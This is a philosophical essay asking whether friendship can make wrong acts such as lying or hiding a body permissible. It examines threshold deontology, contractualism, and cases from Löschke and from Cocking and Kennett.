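# Can friendship make a wrong act permissible or required?

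## Constraints, thresholds and duties to friends

On most moral theories, we owe our friends help and loyalty that we do not owe to strangers, and letting a friend down is a worse failing than turning away someone we have never met. Theories disagree about whether friendship can also make it right, or even required, to do something for a friend that would plainly be wrong to do for a stranger.

If a man down the street badly needs help moving house on Sunday, helping him would be kind, but he has no complaint if you stay at home. If he is a close friend, he does have one. The favour he needs might instead be a lie. Perhaps he skipped work on Friday and will lose his job unless you tell his employer that you drove him to hospital that morning. You should not tell that lie for a stranger. Thoughtful people disagree about whether you may, or ought to, tell it for a friend, and some of them think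 the friendship makes no difference.

The disagreement is over whether the act is wrong, which is separate from whether to forgive it. Nearly everyone would blame a man who lied for his oldest friend less than a man who lied for money, but they can still think both should have told the truth. Philosophers call an act justified if it is not wrong, all things considered, and excused if it is wrong but the person who did it deserves little or no blame.

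### Three statuses

Piers Rawling's *Deontology*, a short introduction to the field, describes a common picture of morality in which every act belongs to exactly one of three categories: required, impermissible or optional. Optional acts are those we may either do or leave undone, and they include both lazing around next weekend and spending it on good deeds that go beyond the call of duty. An act's category is called its deontic status.

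A deontic change is a change in whether an act is optional, required or impermissible, and the changes that matter here are those a relationship brings about. Three statuses allow six changes. Helping someone move goes from optional to required when that person is a friend, and hardly anyone objects to that. Philosophers dispute two changes, in which an act that would be wrong if done for a stranger becomes optional or required when done for a friend. The other three run in the opposite direction and raise fewer problems. For example, staying silent while people mock someone may be optional if that person is a stranger but wrong if they are your friend. This is the same as speaking up going from optional to required.

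Suppose a woman can save either two children from drowning or one, and knows none of them. Many philosophers think she ought to save the two. If the one is her own son, most people think she may at least save him, and some think she must. Most people therefore accept that a relationship can make it permissible to leave two children to drown, which would otherwise be wrong. But in this case she fails to help the two children rather than pushing them in. The real dispute is over acts in the narrower sense, such as lying to someone, killing him or hiding evidence from his family. Stating it properly requires an account of why such acts are wrong even when they would do some good.

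### Constraints

In its plainest form, consequentialism holds that the right act is the one that leads to the best outcome overall. Deontologists reject this, many because they believe in constraints, which are prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. Rawling's example is an angry mob that will kill many innocent people unless you kill one innocent person to calm it. A consequentialist might tell you to kill that person, while a deontologist may well say you must not, whatever follows.

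Consequentialists can answer examples of this kind by saying that a killing is a much worse event than an ordinary death, so that killing one person to save several from, say, kidney failure makes the world worse. In the standard test for a constraint, therefore, the deaths you could prevent are also killings. Someone is about to kill two innocent people, and you can stop him only by killing one innocent person yourself. Most believers in constraints say that you must not kill the one.

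This verdict has a consequence that Stephen Emet (2010), in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, brings out with two men, John and George. John must not kill one person to stop George from killing two. Equally, George must not kill one person to stop John from killing two. Now try to explain both verdicts by a single ranking of outcomes that applies to everybody. Write J1 for the outcome in which John kills one person, J2 for the one in which he kills two, and G1 and G2 for the same with George. The prohibition on John requires J1 to rank below G2. The prohibition on George requires G1 to rank below J2. And any sane ranking puts two killings by the same man below one, so G2 ranks below G1, and J2 below J1. String these together:

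J1 < G2 < G1 < J2 < J1

John's one killing would have to be worse than itself. Treating every killing as infinitely bad avoids this contradiction, but it implies that a million killings are no worse than one, which Emet reasonably finds hard to believe.

So no ranking of outcomes that all agents share can produce the constraint. John has to avoid killing by John, and George has to avoid killing by George. Constraints are agent-relative in the sense that the prohibition ultimately refers to the person it binds. David McNaughton and Rawling, in *Deontology*, a 2007 chapter for a handbook of medical ethics, explain this in terms of aims. Consequentialism gives everyone a common aim, such as having as few killings as possible, while a constraint gives each of us a separate aim, not to kill anyone ourselves. This doesn't make morality a matter of opinion, since John, George and any onlooker can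 all agree that neither John nor George may kill.

Many people find the idea suspicious once they see it laid out, because it seems to have me care more about keeping my own hands clean than about a second death. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, revised 2024), Larry Alexander and Michael Moore concede that an ethics built around the agent's own purity has "a narcissistic flavor". The better defence focuses on the victim. Frances Kamm, a leading defender of constraints, argues from the inviolability of persons. If you could permissibly use one person as a mere means whenever that reduced the number of people whom others use as mere means, nobody would have a right against such use. Emet, who doubts that constraints fit any theory based on value alone, thinks a defence like this is more promising than one on which my wrongdoing is especially bad from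 my point of view, though he does not claim that it succeeds.

Some deontologists, such as McNaughton and Rawling, are inclined to deny that there are any constraints, while holding that we have special duties to our friends and families. On a view like theirs, whether to lie to the employer depends on how much harm and good the lie does and how strong a claim the friend has. The question has its full difficulty only for people who think both that some acts are forbidden even when they would do good and that friends have special claims on us. That is a large group, and it probably includes most people who have never read any moral philosophy.

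### Thresholds

Some deontologists hold that constraints have no exceptions. Kant, for example, thought it wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. Others, called threshold or moderate deontologists, accept constraints but think they give way when the stakes reach a certain point, the threshold.

Christa Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares two cases. Leona is a surgeon with five dying patients and one healthy visitor whose organs would save all five. Janik has found a bomb that will kill 10,001 people, and he can disarm it only with a detonator that somebody has placed inside an innocent bystander, who will die if Janik removes it. An absolutist forbids both killings, while a consequentialist who considers only the numbers favours both. A threshold deontologist forbids Leona's and allows Janik's, which seems to match most people's intuitions.

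On this view, breaking a constraint is permissible only if what is at stake reaches T, the threshold for that constraint. Suppose, for illustration, that T for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives saved on balance. Leona, who would save four on balance, falls far short of T, while Janik, who would save 10,000, far exceeds it. T is much lower for lying. Saving one life is surely enough, and for most lies much less would do. Alexander and Moore call this a sliding scale, in which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby. They contrast it with a simpler version that sets one fixed level of disaster for every constraint. The sliding scale is much more plausible, if only because the fixed version would forbid any lie that didn't avert a catastrophe.

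The rule states when an act stops being impermissible, but does not by itself settle whether the act is then optional or required. Threshold deontologists sometimes describe an agent in Janik's position as permitted to kill and sometimes as required to. Either way, they already accept that the size of the stakes can make an impermissible act optional or required. The disputed claim about friendship adds that a relationship can contribute to this change.

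Critics press three objections against thresholds in general, and each has some force.

One objection is that constraints and consequences may not be comparable. If the wrongness of killing one person is a different kind of thing from the value of a thousand lives, it is unclear how that value could ever be great enough to outweigh the wrongness. Alexander and Moore warn that nobody can simply weigh agent-relative reasons against agent-neutral ones without stripping the agent-relative kind of its distinctive character. Threshold deontologists can reply in two ways. The first is to follow Rawling, who treats a constraint as a reason with a strength of its own. For the absolutist that strength is infinite. For the threshold deontologist it is finite, and greater than the value of the life protected would suggest, but a strong enough reason can outweigh it. People make comparisons like this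 all the time. In Rawling's example, someone who has to break a fairly trivial promise to take up a great career opportunity should surely break it and apologise afterwards. The second reply is that no weighing goes on below the threshold. Small benefits do not count against a constraint, just as a juror's dislike of the defendant does not count towards guilt, and consequences begin to matter only when they are grave enough. This reply keeps more of what makes constraints special, but its defenders must explain why consequences should suddenly start to count, which leads to the next objection.

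Thresholds look ad hoc. A consequentialist has no use for them because she doesn't need constraints, and a deontologist who believes that persons are inviolable has no obvious reason to add "up to a point". Deontologists may therefore seem to add thresholds only to avoid embarrassing examples about bombs. Johnson replies that the reason for having constraints is also a reason for having thresholds. She argues that respecting the dignity of persons requires us not to treat them in certain ways, but also to take account of how our actions and inactions affect everyone, including the 10,001 people near Janik's bomb. This seems to me the strongest available reply because it relies only on what deontologists already believe. However, it explains why there should be some threshold, but not why it should be set at one point rather than another.

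A related charge is that once the threshold is crossed the theory turns into consequentialism, and the victim becomes, in Alexander's phrase, one of the "expendable resources". Johnson answers with Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. To infringe a constraint is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so impermissibly. Janik infringes the constraint on killing without violating it, and the constraint still applies to him. Johnson's evidence is how we think people should feel about what they do. If Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives away a million dollars with pride and without hesitation and saves 10,000 lives, we admire her. If Janik cuts open the bystander just as cheerfully, something is badly wrong with him, although he too saves 10,000 lives on balance and does what he ought to. He should feel what Johnson, borrowing from Stephen de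 Wijze, calls tragic remorse, and he may owe some reparation. A consequentialist can reply that good people tend to feel terrible about killing and that it is useful that they do, so the feelings do not settle the matter, but they show that there is room for a view on which a justified lie or killing still wrongs someone. Cook defends the moderate position against a similar complaint by Saul Smilansky, who argues that a deontologist who lets consequences override constraints has become a pluralist and should stop calling themselves a deontologist.

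The most common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Why a thousand lives, and not nine hundred or two thousand? Much of this objection is less damaging than it sounds, because many moral boundaries have no exact location. McNaughton and Rawling observe that there is a point, perhaps hard to determine, at which a person has done all he is morally required to do to help strangers, and few people conclude from the difficulty that there is no such point. A boundary can be imprecise and still have clear cases on either side, such as Leona's and Janik's.

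Alexander has a sharper version of the problem, though, which blurring the threshold does not remove. If you are one life short of the threshold, it seems you could make killing an innocent person permissible by dragging one more person into danger, so that the killing now saves enough people. That is absurd. The natural answer is that dangers you create in order to reach the threshold do not count towards it. I think this is right, but it adds another rule to the theory, which will not reassure a critic who already found thresholds ad hoc.

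None of these objections is specific to friendship. A reader who finds them decisive can conclude either that constraints are absolute, so friendship can never make a lie or a killing right, or that there are no constraints, so the friend's claim is weighed with everything else. The question remains open for readers who think both options are worse than a vague threshold.

### Two claims about agents

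The fact that constraints are agent-relative does not imply that their thresholds are too. The constraint on killing is agent-relative because it requires each person not to kill anyone herself. Its threshold is how much has to be at stake before she may. Threshold deontologists usually assume that this amount is the same for everyone. Suppose that a passer-by is standing next to Janik with the same knife and the same information. If Janik may take out the detonator, so may she. If the bomb would kill only three people, neither of them may.

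The argument about John and George shows that it matters to John whether he himself is the killer, but it gives no reason to think that John's threshold is lower than George's.

An agent-relative threshold can be reached for one person but not for another in the same situation. In the case of the lie about the hospital, suppose your friend's colleague also knows that he skipped work and could tell the same lie with the same effect. If thresholds are the same for everyone, either both of you may lie or neither may. If they are agent-relative, the threat to his job might justify your lie but not hers. Jörg Löschke proposed in 2025 that friendship can make this kind of difference. Such a proposal needs a separate argument that explains what about being a friend changes the threshold.

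### What we owe to friends

If friendship can make a wrong act permissible or required, the obvious candidate for an explanation is that we have duties to our friends. Seth Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, sorts duties by the people to whom we owe them. We owe general duties, such as the duty not to kill, to everyone. We owe special duties to particular people because of some interaction or relationship. Associative duties are special duties that come from a morally important relationship, such as that between friends, lovers, comrades-in-arms, or parents and children. Promises also create special duties, but a promise to a stranger does not make him an associate. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) describes commitments to friends as tacit and places them somewhere between promises, which we make explicitly, and ties to our parents, which we never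 chose.

Duties to friends are agent-relative in their own right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, Peter is thinking of buying Mary a dinner that she will enjoy. Her enjoyment gives him a reason to buy it, and it would give Paul a reason too if he could pay for it. Peter has a second reason, which Paul lacks, because he is Mary's friend. McNaughton and Rawling add that if you betray a friend, she has a moral complaint against you that nobody else has, and that a person who did not recognise such a tie would not be much of a friend.

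Philosophers disagree about where associative duties come from. Some say that close relationships are part of a good life, or lead to other good things, and that nobody can have one without acknowledging its duties. Lazar prefers the view that the relationship is valuable in itself and that the duties are the proper response to that value, so a person who ignores them misunderstands the relationship. On either account, an associative duty can require more of us than a general one. For example, we ought to go to more trouble for a sister than for a stranger with the same need.

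On a common view, associative duties, such as those we owe friends, can outweigh our own convenience and other people's claims to our help, but they cannot override serious negative duties, meaning duties not to harm others. Lazar calls this view the orthodoxy and rejects it. He lists Elizabeth Ashford, Diane Jeske, Simon Keller, Niko Kolodny, Jeff McMahan, Thomas Pogge, T. M. Scanlon and Samuel Scheffler among its supporters. He counts Frances Kamm and Thomas Hurka as more sympathetic to the other side.

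In Scanlon's best-known example, a friend would steal a kidney for you if you needed one. Scanlon finds the thought of such a friend unnerving, because if he respects other people's bodies so little, your own kidneys are safe only because he happens to like you. The example suggests that real friendship rests on respect for persons in general, and that breaking a constraint for a friend's sake would also be a defect in the friendship. Thomas Nagel, in a review of Scanlon's book, also mentions stealing a kidney for a friend, as one of the things most of us would never even consider. He thinks the theft is not on "the menu of options" at all, so we don't weigh the friend's need against it. If constraints work this way, strengthening the reason to help a friend, as some accounts of partiality do, will not weaken them.

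Fairness also supports the common view. An outsider may ask why other people should get more benefits just because they have friends and he isn't one of them. Defenders of special duties have some trouble answering him even when all he loses is help. If he loses a kidney or is lied to for the sake of someone's friend, he bears the burden of a relationship he has no part in, and "but she is my friend" is a poor justification to give him.

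Threshold deontologists already accept that the needs of enough strangers can override the constraint on killing, so they may still think the orthodoxy gives too little weight to friendship. If I have a stronger duty to save my friend than to save a stranger, it is odd for that extra strength to count for nothing when saving my friend would violate a constraint. One would expect it to lower the threshold a little. Lazar presses a challenge of this sort for the hardest case, killing an innocent person to protect someone close. A defender of the orthodoxy can answer that only a catastrophe meets the threshold, and that a single death is not a catastrophe in the required sense, whoever's friend the person was. That answer is easier to give about killing than about lying, since everyone agrees that much less than a catastrophe can justify a lie.

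The orthodoxy concerns serious negative duties, so someone can accept all of it and still think that you may tell a small lie for a friend that you should not tell for a stranger, because the lie does its hearer little harm. The disputed kind of deontic change is therefore easiest to defend when a lie hurts its hearer little and helps the friend a great deal, and it gets harder to defend as the harm to the third party grows.

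## Lying to save a friend's marriage

Löschke opens with a case in which you can save your best friend's marriage by lying to his wife. Your friend has been unfaithful once and deeply regrets it. The couple love each other and their marriage is otherwise going very well, but she would never forgive adultery. Löschke grants that intuitions might differ, but he thinks many people would find the lie permissible and perhaps even required.

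He is probably right about what many people would say, since the threshold for justifying a lie is low and a good marriage is a lot to lose over a single lapse. But this lie concerns the wife's own marriage. She would leave if she knew, which makes the lie very useful to the friend but also a serious wrong to her, because it takes away a decision she would certainly have made. If she were likely to forgive him within a month, the lie would wrong her less and help him less. The more the lie helps him, the more it wrongs her, so the case is harder than it looks to someone thinking mainly about the friend.

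### Whether the friendship matters

To show that friendship makes a wrong act permissible, we need to show that you may tell the lie for your friend and that it would be wrong to tell the same lie for a stranger. Löschke's example gives a verdict only on the lie for the friend.

Suppose you work at the front desk of a hotel. A guest you have never met spent last night there with another woman, and in the morning he tells you, in tears, about his marriage. His situation is the same as the friend's. His wife calls and asks whether he was alone.

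Some people will think a hotel receptionist may lie to the wife. If so, saving a good marriage justifies the lie whoever tells it, and the most friendship can do is make it required, as it does with helping someone move house. Others will think the receptionist should not lie, but many of them will have reasons that do not concern friendship. A receptionist normally can't tell whether a guest is sorry or has had other affairs. She can also avoid lying by saying that the hotel does not discuss its guests. A best friend can rarely avoid the question this way, because if the wife asks "Was he with you on Friday?" and the answer is "I'd rather not say", she will infer that he wasn't.

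Friends usually know each other well and have no discreet way to avoid answering, but a stranger could be in the same position. To isolate the effect of friendship, suppose the receptionist is certain of the guest's character and can't stay silent. It is then much less obvious that she must tell the truth, at least to a person who thinks the friend may lie. Anyone who still sees a difference between the two has found a case in which friendship itself makes a wrong act permissible; otherwise, they should conclude that the threshold for justified lying is the same for both and that saving a good marriage meets it. The comparison matters a good deal to Löschke because his explanation relies heavily on what friends know about each other.

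The wife may also be your friend, as a best friend's wife often is. In *Value and Friendship* (2006), Hurka defends the view that constraints have greater force when they concern people close to us, so lying to someone close is worse than lying to a stranger. If that is right, friendship with the wife makes the lie harder to justify, even if friendship with the husband makes it easier. Where you are equally close to both, it is hard to see how friendship could favour lying.

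Hurka also describes a more modest position, on which lying to a friend is no more wrong than lying to anyone else, and we are only more reluctant to do it. If that is right, friendship with the wife makes the lie harder to tell but no worse. Similarly, perhaps friendship with the husband makes us more willing to lie for him but no more entitled to. Someone who accepts the modest position about one friendship needs a reason to reject it about the other.

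Suppose instead that your friend doesn't want you to lie, because he would rather tell his wife and lose her than keep her by deceit. Your lie would still save the marriage, but few people would think that friendship lets you tell it over his objection. On the intensifier account, friendship only strengthens our reasons to promote a friend's welfare, so his objection would matter only insofar as it affected how well his life went. A defender can answer that a marriage preserved against his will is worth less to him than it seems. A simpler explanation of why you shouldn't lie is that friends owe each other respect for their decisions as well as help.

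### The friend who would not ask

Löschke's example works best if the friend would be glad of the lie, but a follower of Aristotle will say that a really good friend would not be. The *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes friendships based on usefulness, pleasure and virtue. Aristotle calls the last kind perfect friendship, and it exists between good people who wish each other well for the other's own sake. Such friends "neither ask nor give base services, but (one may say) even prevent them". He also holds that a truthful man avoids falsehood as something base.

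Together these remarks give an argument against the lie. Lying is base, a base act does not become fine because it benefits a friend, and a friend who cared about your character as well as his own marriage would not want you to lie. Aristotle thinks that when a friend has gone wrong but can still reform, we should help his character, and that this is more typical of friendship than rescuing his property. A friend who deeply regrets a single infidelity is a clear case of someone who can reform. You could instead go with him when he tells his wife, and let him stay with you if she throws him out.

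Löschke thinks that resistance to these permissions often rests on a slippery-slope argument. Someone who accepts the lie need not accept killing a person to get a friend a good job, or embezzling money to take the children to Paris. This is a fair answer to a critic who fears where the permission might lead, but the Aristotelian objects to the lie itself.

A better reply is that calling the lie base assumes what is in dispute, which is whether lying would be a decent thing to do for a man in trouble. A general preference for truthfulness does not settle that. Aristotle himself is flexible about similar conflicts. He thinks we should usually repay a debt before doing a friend a favour, but that a man who was ransomed from brigands should ransom his own father rather than his ransomer if he must choose between them. Here a close relationship overrides a debt. Aristotle adds that such questions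 are hard to decide with precision, because they vary with the size of the service and with how noble or necessary it is. Leaving a debt unpaid is less base than deceiving someone about her marriage, so the example does not excuse the lie, but it shows that his ethics leaves room for exceptions.

Perfect friendships are also rare, as Aristotle admits, and a frightened man who has just cheated on his wife is unlikely to be in one. A better man would refuse the lie, but that doesn't settle what you may do for this one. The Aristotelian argument is most convincing when the friend is the sort of person it describes, and such a friend has probably already told you not to lie.

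### What the wife could reject

T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that no real friend would steal a kidney for you, has a more systematic account of how friendship and morality fit together. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he defends contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, we compare the burdens that it and its alternatives would place on people. If a rule burdens you, but every alternative would burden somebody else more, you cannot reasonably reject it. The comparison counts only the reasons people have because of their situation, not their individual tastes. Burdens include lost welfare, unfair treatment, and being unable to live by something one has good reason to value.

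Friendship is one of those things, and Scanlon relies on this to show that morality leaves room for friendship. We could reasonably reject a principle that demanded strict neutrality between friends and strangers, because it would make friendship impossible. He thinks friendship leaves room for morality too, because it already includes respect for strangers' rights, as the kidney example suggests.

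This method seems to count against the lie in the marriage case. Married people could object to a principle that allows people to deceive a friend's spouse whenever that would save a good marriage, because they could never be sure that what their spouse's friends told them was true. Scanlon makes a similar point about privacy. It does us little good if people merely happen not to listen to our phone calls, because we need to be able to count on their not listening. The unfaithful husband could object to a stricter principle because it would cost him his marriage. His objection has some weight, but he, unlike his wife, caused his own predicament. A defender of the lie could propose a narrower principle that covers only a single, sincerely regretted lapse in an otherwise happy marriage, but the wife would have much the same objection, since she would be deceived about exactly that.

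A critic in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* argued in 2023 that Scanlon cannot explain when friendship makes an otherwise wrong act permissible. Abby, a stranger, is about to lose a kidney, and another stranger is about to break a leg. You can easily prevent either accident but not both, so you must help Abby. If the leg belongs to your friend Bruce, it seems that you may help him instead, and Scanlon would almost certainly agree. Yet he denies that you may steal a kidney even to save a friend's life. It is odd that you may let Abby lose a kidney to spare a friend a broken leg, but may not take a stranger's kidney to keep a friend alive.

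The critic has counterexamples in both directions to the natural explanation, that you merely fail to help Abby whereas the thief does harm. You may not leave a stranger in an alligator's jaws to wave to a friend across the lagoon, although you would only be failing to help the stranger. And if you can't avoid stepping on somebody's gouty toes, you may step on a stranger's to spare your friend's, even if the stranger's gout is worse, although you would be causing harm. We might instead require the friend's need to be serious and not much smaller than the stranger's, but that would make it wrong to lend a friend fifty dollars to run her air conditioning in a heatwave when the money could go to people without food or clean water, and many of us think the loan is fine. The critic adds that we cannot say which needs are serious without relying on the moral judgements that the theory should explain.

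This shows that Scanlon has no formula, but he may not need one. The gouty toes case is a poor guide to lying, because there you will hurt someone whatever you do, and friendship only affects whom you hurt. In the wife's case, you can avoid deceiving anyone. A contractualist could therefore hold that friendship affects whom we help, and whom we hurt when we must hurt someone, but never permits us to wrong a person we could have left alone. The limits of the permission to help would still be vague, as most thresholds are.

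The critic's more serious objection is that contractualism permits too little. If true friendship already respects whatever morality requires, it is hard to see how friends could object to a moral principle on friendship's behalf. Besides, nearly every principle leaves some way of being a friend. After saving Abby's kidney, you can still drive Bruce to hospital and take him to physiotherapy. A principle that makes you save Abby therefore only makes you a less good friend, which is a weak complaint compared with the loss of a kidney. The critic concludes that Scanlon's contractualism protects only "okay" friendships, such as you might have with a colleague who sits with you at lunch but would not read your draft or fetch you from the airport at two in the morning.

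Scanlon's defenders might reply that we should compare whole lives under a principle, and that always having to put strangers' greater needs before a friend's would be a heavy burden. The critic can answer that going without basic aid is a heavier one, which is plausible in a world with as much need as ours. This answer leaves contractualists with a very demanding morality and makes Scanlon's reassurance about friendship look too quick.

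Neither objection gives much support to the lie. Nearly all of the critic's cases are about whom to help, and the critic does not claim that a good friend will help you move a body. Someone could agree that good friendship needs more room than Scanlon gives it and still deny that it includes lying to people about their own marriages.

### When the friend is on the receiving end

In the marriage case, the lie you tell for your friend harms his wife. Friendship also seems to affect what you may do to the friend himself, when he is the one both harmed and helped.

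Paternalism is the clearest example. You act paternalistically towards someone if, for their own good and without their consent, you step in to stop them making what you think is a mistake. David Enoch points out that it would be much more objectionable for a distant colleague to hide his candy than for his wife to. Ellen Fox describes Cathy, whose partner has just left her by answering machine. Cathy starts packing for a two-day drive to see him, although missing her presentation in the morning would end her career. Her friend Elizabeth hides her car keys. Fox thinks the bonds of friendship help to justify this.

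Two contributors to *The Ethics of Partiality* (2025), the special issue of The Monist that included Löschke's paper, disagree. Cathy is distraught and faces a severe loss, and those facts would be reasons for anyone to stop her. Elizabeth's friendship puts her in a position to see them. If Cathy had calmly decided that the man mattered more to her than the job, hiding the keys would be far harder to defend, even though Elizabeth would be just as much her friend.

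They propose the Modifying View instead. In clear cases, reasons unrelated to the relationship settle whether an intervention is permissible, and friendship then makes a permissible one admirable or required and an impermissible one worse. In their example, William is furious with his supervisor and reaches for his phone to resign. His friend Sarah knows that he likes his job and always regrets what he does in this state, so she takes the phone out of his hand. That is permissible, and because she is his friend it may be her duty. In another version, William is calm and only wants to tell the supervisor that he will not put up with such treatment. If Sarah takes the phone then, she wrongs him, and the wrong is worse because she is his friend. He can complain, "How can you do this to me as my friend?!"

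On the Modifying View, friendship does not make a clearly wrong intervention permissible. Where the other reasons leave the matter open, it can count decisively for or against intervening. Stephen, for example, keeps smoothing things over when his friend Simon provokes people in meetings. Any one of these rescues might be fine, but after a while they suggest that Simon can't look after himself, and a friendship between equals starts to resemble a guardianship. The view also fits the case of the husband who has calmly decided to confess. A friend who lies to the wife for the husband's own good, against that decision, deceives her and treats him paternalistically, and the friendship makes this worse.

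Advice and criticism are milder ways of interfering, and friendship loosens the rules on them much more. In an example from Duncan's *I Thought We Were Friends!* (2025), a stranger in a restaurant is being helpful if she recommends the steamed clams because the place is known for them, but if she recommends them because they are better for your cholesterol, you may fairly ask what business it is of hers. A close friend can say the same thing without overstepping, and might be at fault for keeping quiet. Duncan explains that friendship licenses care for a person's well-being as a whole, which gives a friend standing to raise matters that are none of a stranger's business. Friends still have no authority over each other, so they may offer reasons but can't issue orders as a parent might to a child. As his friend, you may therefore tell the unfaithful husband that he has behaved badly and ought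 to confess, but the hotel receptionist should not.

The same closeness makes a friend's words more dangerous, because we give friends' opinions extra weight and they help shape how we see ourselves. Duncan imagines a student, Phelipé, who has recently resolved to put his studies first and wants to spend an hour or two at a party the night before a test. His friend Alex lists the times he has stayed out too late and tells him not to go. Everything Alex says is true, and he is entitled to raise it. But from a friend it implies a judgment that Phelipé cannot keep his own resolutions. Duncan thinks Alex would do better to help Phelipé plan when to leave and say he trusts him to stick to the plan. She claims only that Phelipé could reasonably object, not that Alex acts wrongly.

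Other constraints become stricter between friends, in large part because of trust. Duncan distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them, as we rely on other drivers to follow traffic rules. When we trust people, we ask them to care about what matters to us for our sake, so if they let us down we may feel betrayed as well as annoyed. A lie to a friend can therefore be wrong both as a lie and as a betrayal. Hurka suggests something slightly different, that the ordinary constraint on lying simply weighs more between intimates. The appeal to betrayal covers more, since people can betray a friend without lying to anyone. If your friend told you about the affair in confidence, you would betray him by volunteering the truth to his wife. If she is your friend too, she may feel betrayed when she learns that you knew and said nothing.

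Even if friendship can raise the threshold for wronging a friend, it does not follow that it can also lower the threshold for wronging someone else on the friend's behalf. Your friend has a stronger claim to the truth from you because of your friendship. A wife who hardly knows you has no part in that friendship, and it does not obviously explain why you should owe her less honesty than the receptionist does.

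## Helping a friend hide a body

In *Friendship and Moral Danger*, Cocking and Kennett (2000) discuss a much grimmer favour than the one-sentence lie in the marriage case. Their example comes from the Australian film *Death in Brunswick*.

Carl, a cook at a seedy nightclub, is weak, vain and disorganised. He drinks too much and has annoyed the owners by falling in love with a young barmaid. One night the club's heavies beat up Mustapha, a kitchen hand who deals drugs. Someone warns Carl to keep quiet, and Mustapha hears that Carl was to blame. Hours later Mustapha, still badly hurt, comes into the kitchen and attacks Carl, who happens to be holding a long-pronged fork. Mustapha runs onto the prongs and dies. Carl panics and rings his best friend Dave, an easy-going family man, who drives to the club over the protests of his wife, June. When Dave sees the body, he says they must call the police.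 Carl begs him not to, because he couldn't cope with jail, and Dave gives in and takes charge. They take the body to the cemetery where Dave works. There he forces open a coffin in an unfilled grave, tramples the rotting corpse to make space for Mustapha, and shuts the lid. Later both men tell Mustapha's distressed widow and son that they know nothing about his disappearance.

Dave kills nobody, but he does several things that would normally be wrong. He lies to two people who have as good a claim to the truth as anyone, hides a death from the police, mistreats two dead bodies and abuses his job at the cemetery. The widow and son suffer most. They can't hold a funeral, and for all they know Mustapha has walked out on them. In the marriage case, a successful lie lets the wife go on living happily with her husband, but here, the longer the lie holds, the longer the family waits for a dead man.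 Dave also wrongs the relatives of the person in the coffin, even if they never find out, and June could lose him to prison. The men who beat Mustapha up benefit, since a police inquiry would probably have uncovered the beating.

Carl's gain from Dave's help is less certain than it looks. Carl has a true and fairly good story to tell the police, because Mustapha attacked him and the death was an accident. Dave spares him the risk of jail, which terrifies him, but hiding the body will make the accident look like murder if anyone ever opens the grave.

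### A good friend who does wrong

Cocking and Kennett begin with the old joke that a friend will help you move house and a good friend will help you move a body. They think the joke has some truth in it. On the most natural reading of their paper, Dave acts wrongly when he helps Carl hide a body, and he does so because he is a good friend to Carl.

Their argument starts from the claim that a close friend is receptive to the other's direction. She takes an interest in things because he cares about them, and is ready to do things because he asks, without first checking his wishes against her own tastes or principles. They find this in *Pride and Prejudice*, where Elizabeth Bennet tells Darcy that a person who is fond of someone will often grant a request "without waiting for arguments to reason one into it". They contrast her with someone who responds to a friend only after passing his wishes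 through a moral filter. Such a person may be admirable, but, as Elder sums up the worry in *Why Bad People Can’t Be Good Friends*, she is too much of a goody-two-shoes to make a very good friend.

Unlike her, Dave thinks they should call the police, and Carl gives him no argument against it. Dave helps because Carl is frightened. Few people who watch the film would call Dave a bad friend for this. His readiness to respond to Carl makes him a good friend, and it also takes him to the cemetery. Cocking and Kennett infer that a relationship that leads someone morally astray in this way can still be a real friendship, and they claim that such relationships are valuable in their own right. Friendship of any kind carries this danger, because even decent people get into trouble, and the only way to avoid it altogether is to have no friends. Cocking and Kennett open their paper with George Orwell's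 reply to Gandhi, who had warned that loyalty to a friend can lead a person into wrongdoing. Orwell agreed that it can, but he thought that being human includes sometimes being willing to "commit sins for the sake of loyalty".

The film fits this account of friendship less neatly than it seems to, because Dave does have a moral filter. He checks Carl's wish against his principles, finds that it fails, and goes along with it anyway. The case shows that a friend's plea can still move someone after moral scrutiny has gone against it, which is a more interesting and probably truer claim than that friends act without scrutiny. Friendship's influence has limits, though. Koltonski (2016), in *A Good Friend Will Help You Move a Body*, points out that if you had committed a premeditated murder, a good friend could refuse to help with the body without betraying the friendship. Cocking and Kennett can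 accept this, since they say only that friendship sometimes leads us astray.

A larger gap in the argument is that Dave could be a good friend in helping without being a bad friend if he refused. Cocking and Kennett suggest that close friendship might even require acting against morality for a friend's welfare. The film supports only the weaker claim that Dave's help is compatible with being a good friend. To support the stronger one, we would have to think worse of Dave as a friend if he had refused, and that depends on how he refused. Suppose he had got out of bed, driven over, declined to touch the body, and sat with Carl until the police came. He could have found Carl a lawyer the next morning and visited him in prison if it came to that. Carl might have been furious, but it is hard to say that Dave would have let him down in the way he would have by hanging up and going back to sleep.

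### Whether a true friend would refuse

Others hold that true friends help each other to do the right thing, so Dave fails Carl as well as the widow. Löschke finds this view overly moralistic, and in its simple form it is. Pismenny and Brogaard (2022), in *Vices of Friendship*, argue that friendship does not require friends to improve each other's character. They note that Aristotle, whom people usually cite in favour of this requirement, counted wit, humour and industriousness among the virtues, so the improvement he had in mind was not only moral.

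Elder defends a subtler version. She thinks a good friendship needs both closeness, which includes treating a friend's concerns as reasons to act, and care for how well the friend's life actually goes. The care protects each friend from the other's worst ideas, and the closeness keeps the care from becoming paternalism. Elder imagines someone who reports a friend to his boss for lateness so that he will face the consequences and become a better person, which is hardly friendly. Dave would have been unfriendly in the same way if he had called the police to teach Carl responsibility, but calling them because Mustapha had a wife and a son would not have been paternalistic.

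Elder then adds the premise, common among philosophers in Aristotle's tradition, that a person's virtues contribute to his living well. Some hold that virtue guarantees a good life, some that a good life is impossible without it, and others only that it is the most reliable way to get one. On each of these views, people with serious vices tend to harm their close friends, by passing on bad traits or reinforcing those the friends already have. Two gamblers who encourage each other may be close and respond eagerly to each other's wishes, but together they lose their money. Elder thinks a good friend will not help you hurt yourself.

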